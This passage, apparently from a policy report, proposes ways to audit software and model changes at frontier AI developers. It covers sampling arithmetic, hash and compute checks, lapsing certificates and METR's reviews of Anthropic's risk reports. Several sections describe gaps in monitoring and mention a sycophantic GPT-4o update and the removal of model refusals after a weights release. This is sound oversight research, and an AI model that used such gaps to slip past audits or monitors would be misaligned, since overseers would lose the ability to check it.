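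The 2.6 figure also partly reflects speed, because two of the four measures DORA uses to sort teams are how often a team releases software and how quickly a finished change reaches users. A board that delays changes would push a team towards the lowest group even if it prevented some failures.

DORA observes that companies often add approvals after something goes wrong, so teams with boards may have had more failures to begin with. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether the boards or the failures came first. DORA also recruited respondents by promoting the survey online and asking people to pass it on, rather than by random sampling. It acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organisations already familiar with the methods it recommends.

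Forrester's *The New Change Management*, based on the analyst firm's own survey, similarly reports no correlation between sending every change to a board and the failure rate. But Forrester also found that effective change management in general was associated with much better availability. It criticized companies that apply the same heavy procedure to low-risk changes as to riskier ones.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data than either survey. It analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that 1.6% of them caused an incident, which amounted to more than 13,000 incidents. Failed changes accounted for a quarter of the high-severity incidents that harmed consumers and the market. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, and firms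 that released changes more often had fewer incidents.

The FCA doubted the value of some boards, which approved over 90% of the major changes in its data. At some firms, the board had rejected none. A high approval rate does not prove that a board is useless, since people may fix or drop weak proposals before the meeting. The FCA also found that firms with long-established governance had more successful changes. On this evidence, companies need some control over changes, but there is little sign that a board adds much to a good review by colleagues.

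All of this research may be dated. DORA's findings on approval come from a time when people wrote nearly all the code, whereas AI now writes most of it at the leading AI developers. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises newer research in which AI helped teams release more but often reduced stability.

### How auditors test software changes

Auditors of listed companies examine software changes because a faulty or fraudulent one can distort the accounts. They usually take their list of changes from the live system or the tool that installs new code, since a list drawn from forms would omit changes that nobody submitted for approval. After checking that the list is complete, they pick a sample and, for each one, look for the request, the test results and an approval from somebody other than the author. They also check who can alter the live system directly.

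Auditors typically sample about 25 changes to test a control that operates many times a day. If 10% of all changes lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 7% of the time (0.9^25). A company can offer stronger evidence if its software blocks the installation of unapproved code. The auditor can then try to install an unapproved change, find out who can turn off the block, and search the logs for times when someone did.

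Peer review in a version control system, which stores every edit to the code, also records who wrote each change and who approved it. DORA counts this as one of the method's advantages. The record largely solves the problem of undocumented changes, like the solvent pump that a technician fitted without paperwork.

These audits test whether somebody authorised a change, which is weak evidence that the change was a good idea. The Swedish bank Swedbank had documented change controls when a software change caused an outage. Its regulator found that none of them had caught the problem, according to sysdesign-wiki's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023).

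### Whether frontier models meet the same conditions

The nuclear rule requires a stable safety analysis to compare each change with. The FDA's plans require the manufacturer to be able to largely predict and measure the effects of updates. Software teams can work with a less stable baseline and less predictable effects, provided they notice failures and can quickly reverse the changes that caused them. How well AI developers meet these conditions depends on what they are changing.

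| AI change | Stable analysis to compare with | Predictable effects | Quick reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a system prompt | Partly; earlier test results exist | Partly | Yes, often within minutes |
| Replacement misuse filter | Yes, if the developer keeps a fixed set of tests | Mostly, for known attacks | Yes, once somebody notices a fault |
| New checkpoint on the developer's own servers | Partly; old tests may miss new abilities | No | Usually, but not for harm already done |
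| Publishing a model's parameters | Partly, for the same reason | No | No |

One question in the nuclear rule is whether a change could make possible a type of accident that nobody has analysed. A developer could seldom honestly answer no for a new checkpoint, because models acquire abilities that their developers did not plan and tests usually detect only what they were designed to detect. If developers applied the rule strictly, nearly every new frontier model would need outside approval.

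The questions suit narrower changes better. When a developer moves an existing model to another kind of chip, it can give both versions the same tasks and compare the answers, much as the plant did when it replaced its mainframe. It would still need a large and varied set of tasks, because a fault may affect only some requests, as Anthropic's server faults did in 2025.

Advance approval works for Fibresolve because the software does one job and two numbers measure most of what matters. A general-purpose model has too many uses to be assessed that way. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o could have passed a plan written around the company's existing tests. Misuse filters are better suited to advance approval, because a developer can set the standard for their replacements beforehand.

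The condition that AI developers meet most often is being able to reverse a change quickly, at least for models on their own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But reversal helps only after somebody notices the fault, and Anthropic's missing filters went unnoticed for eleven months. Reversal also can't undo a cyberattack that a model has already carried out.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, also called its weights, it cannot recall them. Anyone can copy them, and users can train away the model's refusals or run it without the developer's filters. A thief who steals unpublished weights can do the same. Reviewing lightly and fixing problems later therefore doesn't work for a release of weights, and the developer needs to finish its full assessment before publication.

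The nuclear rule's last criterion, which covers the methods behind the safety analysis, is the most useful to AI developers. A nuclear operator must get approval before adopting a more optimistic calculation, while an AI developer that shortens an evaluation faces few duties under current laws and policies. AI developers could adopt a similar rule without spending much by running the old and new evaluations on the same models and asking for an independent review if the new one gave more reassuring results. A few models may not be enough to reveal the difference, and the old evaluation may have been wrong, but the reviewer would at least have both sets of results.

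## How an auditor could test whether AI changes were assessed

An auditor at an AI developer would need two tests. A completeness test checks whether every change has a change record, by starting from the models, settings and filters that are running and working back to the files. An adequacy test checks, for a sample of changes, whether each review was sound and was done before the change. A company can pass one test and fail the other. The plant with the unrecorded solvent pump would pass the adequacy test if its other files were sound, and the Williams valve change would pass the completeness test even though its review was late and poor.

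### Working back from what is running

To test whether the change records are complete, the auditor picks several moments since the last audit, preferably at random, and asks the developer to show the checkpoint, system prompt, filters and settings that every product and internal tool was using at each one. Each difference between one moment and the next should have a change record.

An auditor can check fairly easily whether the model in service is the one the safety testers examined by comparing the two files' hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and altering even one parameter produces a different code, so if the hashes match, the models are the same. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison among its example tests, along with searching the history of the training code for undocumented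 changes. A different hash can have a legitimate cause, because developers compress models and adapt them to different chips. The auditor may then need a record that links the two files and shows that somebody compared the models' answers. Comparing hashes also won't detect a new system prompt or a faulty server.

For prompts and settings, the auditor can use the version history and the log of what staff installed. Developers have to keep these logs long enough to be audited, which for a yearly audit probably means at least 18 months. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example of an audit finding in which a company deletes key incident data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigates. Logs also miss some faults, like the setting that switched off both filtering and logging for Anthropic's contractors, so the auditor should also send harmless test requests through every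 route to a model.

Training runs leave another trace because they use a lot of computing power. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose compute accounting, which means tracking how a company used its computing power to find significant undisclosed runs. If the known runs account for only 92% of the total, the auditor asks about the other 8%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this is technically hard. A short round of post-training could easily use too little computing power to be noticed.

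The snapshots have to cover internal models too, because a count of launches would miss them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2 that the company had no plans to ship, as The Next Web reported. The *Risk Report* also has a section on how Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally. An auditor could compare the date of each review with the date employees got access.

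Changes to evaluation procedures are the hardest to trace. If testers halve the time experts spend attacking a model, the hashes stay the same. The auditor could instead check timesheets or count the test requests in the logs. If one evaluation took 2,000 expert hours in spring and the next took 900 in autumn, the auditor should find a change record that gives the reason. Without such records, the auditor has to rely on interviews.

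All these checks work best on a developer that is honest but disorganised. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. For the highest levels, they propose ways to detect withheld information, such as sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and protecting or even paying whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion.

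### Judging whether a review was adequate

The quickest way to check whether a review was adequate is to look at when it was completed. It should be complete before anyone outside the test team uses the new version, including employees and the small group of customers in an A/B test, because the A/B test already exposes people to the change.

Next, the auditor works out what the change could plausibly have made worse and whether any test measured it. For the GPT-4o update, this step would have revealed that no test measured sycophancy. The auditor also checks that the version that went live was the one the reviewers saw, and that staff finished the follow-up work. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors look for cases where a company deployed a model despite documented safety concerns or unresolved dissent. The GPT-4o update is an example, because it was released even though expert testers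 were uneasy about it.

An assessment can be inadequate even if its conclusion is correct. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR agreed, partly because of its own tests of the model, but found that the report did not support the conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the staff survey cited in the report was too small and coarse to be much evidence, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". An auditor should record an assessment like Anthropic's as a failure, because the same method could give the wrong answer about the next model.

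A common objection to change reviews is that they produce paperwork without thought, and Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". AI probably makes this worse, because a model that can write code can also write a convincing change record for it in seconds. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems.

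The best check is for the auditor to repeat some of the work. For perhaps five changes in the sample, the auditor could load the old and new versions and run the tests again, which is possible only if the developer has kept both. The auditor could also ask the reviewer to say, without consulting the file, what result would have made them refuse the change, since a reviewer who thought about the change should have an answer.

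### How many changes to check

OSHA expects chemical plants to audit a representative number of changes without saying how many that is. If a fraction p of all reviews are faulty and the auditor picks n changes at random, then:

- chance of finding at least one faulty review = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For this chance to be at least 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). That is 59 changes if 5% of reviews are faulty and 299 if 1% are. The minimum is roughly 3/p.

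The formula assumes that the developer makes a very large number of changes. If there are only 300 changes and three are faulty, the auditor needs to check 189. If there are 40 changes and two are faulty, the auditor needs to check 31, and might as well check all 40.

It also assumes that the auditor recognises every faulty review in the sample. At a 5% failure rate, an auditor who notices only half of them needs to sample 119 changes instead of 59. This seems to matter a good deal in practice, since inspectors in one NRC region found problems nineteen times as often as those in another.

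If all 59 reviews are sound, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are faulty. Up to 14 of 300 reviews could still be faulty. If one of the 59 is faulty, the true rate could be almost 8%, so it makes sense to check more.

To test completeness, the auditor might pick 59 entries at random from the log of installed software and look for the record behind each one. The arithmetic is the same, but a failure now means a missing record.

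### How long a failure stays hidden

If failures are equally likely at any time in the audit cycle, the average wait until the next audit is half the cycle. The auditor then needs time to do the work and report it:

- mean delay to discovery = half the audit cycle + reporting time

If reporting takes two months, the mean delay is 20 months for a three-year cycle, 8 months for a yearly one and 3.5 months for a quarterly one. Monthly audits would reduce it only to 2.5 months, because two of those months are spent on reporting. Under the three-year cycle, a developer that releases a model every month would release about 20 more before the average failure was reported.

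Anthropic's August report shows how quickly a document like this can become outdated. It covered the period up to 15 July and came out on 14 August. METR published its detailed review of one section on 5 November, 16 weeks after the cut-off. By then, Anthropic had made five more launches.

The formula applies only to failures the audit catches. If an auditor samples 59 of 300 changes, any particular bad change has about an 80% chance of being left out of the sample. Sampling is therefore a good way to measure how well a review process works, but it can easily miss a single change that could cause a disaster.

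### An invented developer

Suppose a developer makes 12 model releases, 40 safeguard changes, 300 changes to prompts or settings and five changes to its procedures in a year. If an auditor picked 59 of these 357 changes at random, most would be changes to prompts or settings. On average, the sample would include only two releases, and there would be a 40% chance that it included none of the procedure changes.

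A better plan is to check every large change and sample only the small ones. The table's figure of six hours for a small change is roughly what the NRC's inspectors spent on each item. The other times in the table are guesses.

| Type of change | Per year | Checked | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | 12 | 12 | 60 | 720 |
| Safeguards | 40 | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| Procedures | 5 | 5 | 24 | 120 |
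| Prompts and settings | 300 | 59 | 6 | 354 |
| Total | 357 | 116 | | 1,674 |

Checking everything would take 3,120 hours. The plan roughly halves that but leaves some uncertainty about prompt edits, which developers can usually reverse within minutes. If the developer doubled its rate of change, the auditor would still need to check only about 59 prompt edits, but the work on large changes would double and bring the total to 2,994 hours. A faster pace therefore adds audit hours mainly because the auditor must check every change that is too important to sample.

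These hours may be too low. In an illustrative audit plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 working days for one audit of a developer's safety classifiers, compared with 60 days here for 40 safeguard changes. The table also leaves out the completeness tests.

The plan would take about 42 weeks of one person's time, so five developers of this size might need five or six auditors between them. That is not an enormous number, although people often say there are too few qualified auditors for this kind of work. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, which addressed a much narrower question, took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to about 28 weeks of one person's time.

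Finding people who are both expert and independent is harder. Brundage and colleagues note that many of the experts own shares in the companies they would audit. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly and letting recent employees work only on narrow technical parts of an audit. The work can also be divided, since Gomez and colleagues point out that ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills needed to check logs and access controls. AI specialists could then concentrate on judging adequacy.

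The plan also depends on somebody deciding which changes are large, and there is no agreed definition of a material change. Brundage and colleagues observe that financial auditors have thresholds for this but AI auditors do not. An auditor could instead sort changes by what they touch rather than by their expected effect, and count as large any change to a model's parameters, a filter, a route to the model or an evaluation. Two people would usually agree on which changes qualify without running a test. However, some trivial changes would get a full check, and the sample would probably miss a prompt edit as consequential as the one to Grok in May 2025.

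### When small changes add up

Even 300 sound reviews can miss a serious problem. Suppose the developer tests each prompt edit with 1,000 harmful requests, and the model answers 2% of them in January. Because of chance variation, the test can't reliably detect a change of less than about 1.2 percentage points. If every edit raises the figure by 0.02 points, the model will answer 8% of the harmful requests after 300 edits, at the end of the year. Each reviewer will still have correctly reported no measurable difference, and the auditor will find all 59 sampled reviews sound.

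This happens only if most of the edits move the figure in the same direction. If each one were equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.02 points, the typical drift over 300 edits would be only about 0.35 points. But staff probably loosen prompts more often than they tighten them, because users complain when a chatbot refuses a reasonable request and seldom complain when it answers a dangerous one.

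The auditor can remedy this with little effort by running the same test on January's version and December's, where the difference between 20 answers and 80 is obvious. Revalidating a plant's hazard analysis every five years serves the same purpose, but an AI developer could make this comparison every few months. The developer has to keep the old version and the old test, and it should rerun the test on both versions instead of relying on January's results, in case its scoring method has changed.

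### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues go beyond yearly audits and propose three kinds of check, each matched to how quickly the thing being checked changes:

- Periodic checks, perhaps once or twice a year, cover slow-moving matters such as governance, safety culture and security.
- Event-triggered checks follow a training run, a release, a round of post-training or an incident.
- Continuous automated checks watch the model's behaviour and settings and raise an alert when they depart from what the auditor certified.

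The auditor's certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safeguards and the way customers reach the model, and define which changes count as material. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

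Continuous checks could greatly improve change control. They could detect an unauthorised setting within minutes rather than months, provided they cover it. A developer that wanted to keep its certificate would also have a strong reason to tell the auditor about changes in advance, which Brundage and colleagues ask companies to do. But continuous checks cannot show whether a review was thoughtful, so the auditor still has to read some reviews.

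It is hard to decide which changes should suspend the certificate. If any change did, the invented developer would lose it almost every day. If 25 changes a year were material enough to suspend it and each review took five days, the developer could be without a valid certificate for 125 days a year. Customers would soon ignore the suspensions. Reviewing releases before launch would avoid most of these problems, but a company waiting to launch would put pressure on the auditor.

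Certificates could also delay safety fixes. If a patch to a misuse filter suspends the certificate, a developer might put off the patch until after an important sale. Brundage and colleagues say only that auditors should avoid overreacting to changes. A workable rule might let the certificate stand for, say, ten days after an urgent fix while the auditor checks it. The developer could also agree with the auditor in advance on some types of patch, as makers of medical software do with the FDA. To stop developers from calling every patch urgent, the auditor should check every change made under the exception.

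### Using the developer's own auditors

An outside auditor can't be present for 357 changes a year, but an internal audit team could be. Such a team works for the company and reports to its board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. Gomez and colleagues compare ways an AI developer could staff the team and how often the team could work.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
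| Employees only | They know the systems, and secrets stay inside the company | Outsiders may not trust the results |
| Employees with outside specialists | Adds expertise and credibility; the company can limit who sees the most sensitive material | Harder to coordinate; responsibility can become unclear |
| An outside firm | Quick to set up and looks more independent | Knows the systems less well and needs the most sensitive data to leave the company |
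| Yearly audits | Standard practice and sustainable | Findings may be out of date within months |
| Quarterly or half-yearly audits | More current | A heavy burden on the teams being audited |
| Unscheduled reviews | Can respond to an unexpected event within six to eight weeks | Offer only limited assurance and disrupt other work |
| Continuous automated audits | Find problems almost immediately | Expensive to build, and someone has to audit the tools |

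Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. That seems right for change audits, because employees could trace settings and logs every week without secrets leaving the company, and specialists could judge whether reviews for model releases were adequate. They suggest yearly audits of stable areas, more frequent audits where risks change fastest, and automated checks on systems. Even their rapid option, a review lasting six to eight weeks, is slow for this industry. Anthropic's median gap between launches over the past year was three weeks, so such a review would usually span at least two launches.

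The quality of the audit depends on what the auditors can see. With only policies and organisation charts, they can check only what the company intends to do. They need procedures to judge whether the controls are well designed, interviews and incident records to learn whether people follow them, and logs and model files to confirm what is running. Gomez and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only in a secure room or for a limited time. If even that is impossible, they say, the auditors should state that their assurance is limited.

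Brundage and colleagues do not think internal auditors are independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. An outside auditor could repeat a random sample of the internal team's work. If the results agreed, the outside auditor could rely on the rest with more confidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, on different terms. The reviews examine Anthropic's conclusions about risk, so they aren't change audits, but they are useful early evidence of what an outsider can find out. The first was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic wanted its conclusion about two models to also cover future models within a stated scope. This resembles a certificate with conditions, and it makes the definition of the scope as important as the conclusion.

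A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither.

METR had far more access for the two reviews it published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes training metrics, computing power, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked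 for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR could therefore recalculate Anthropic's figures but not repeat its tests.

METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On a combined index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

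Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than twofold.

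METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

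The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated how close the company was to its own threshold, because the uncertainty was many times larger than the difference. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it. Only someone who had seen both versions of the August report could have spotted the understatement, which is a good reason to compare public and private documents, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

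Readers can check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

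Secrecy should be less of a problem for a change audit, because its main results are counts. An auditor could report that, of 59 sampled prompt changes, 57 had a sound review beforehand, one had a late review and one had none. Competitors would learn nothing from this about how to train a model. Explaining how serious the two failures were would take more detail. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publishing a redacted version.
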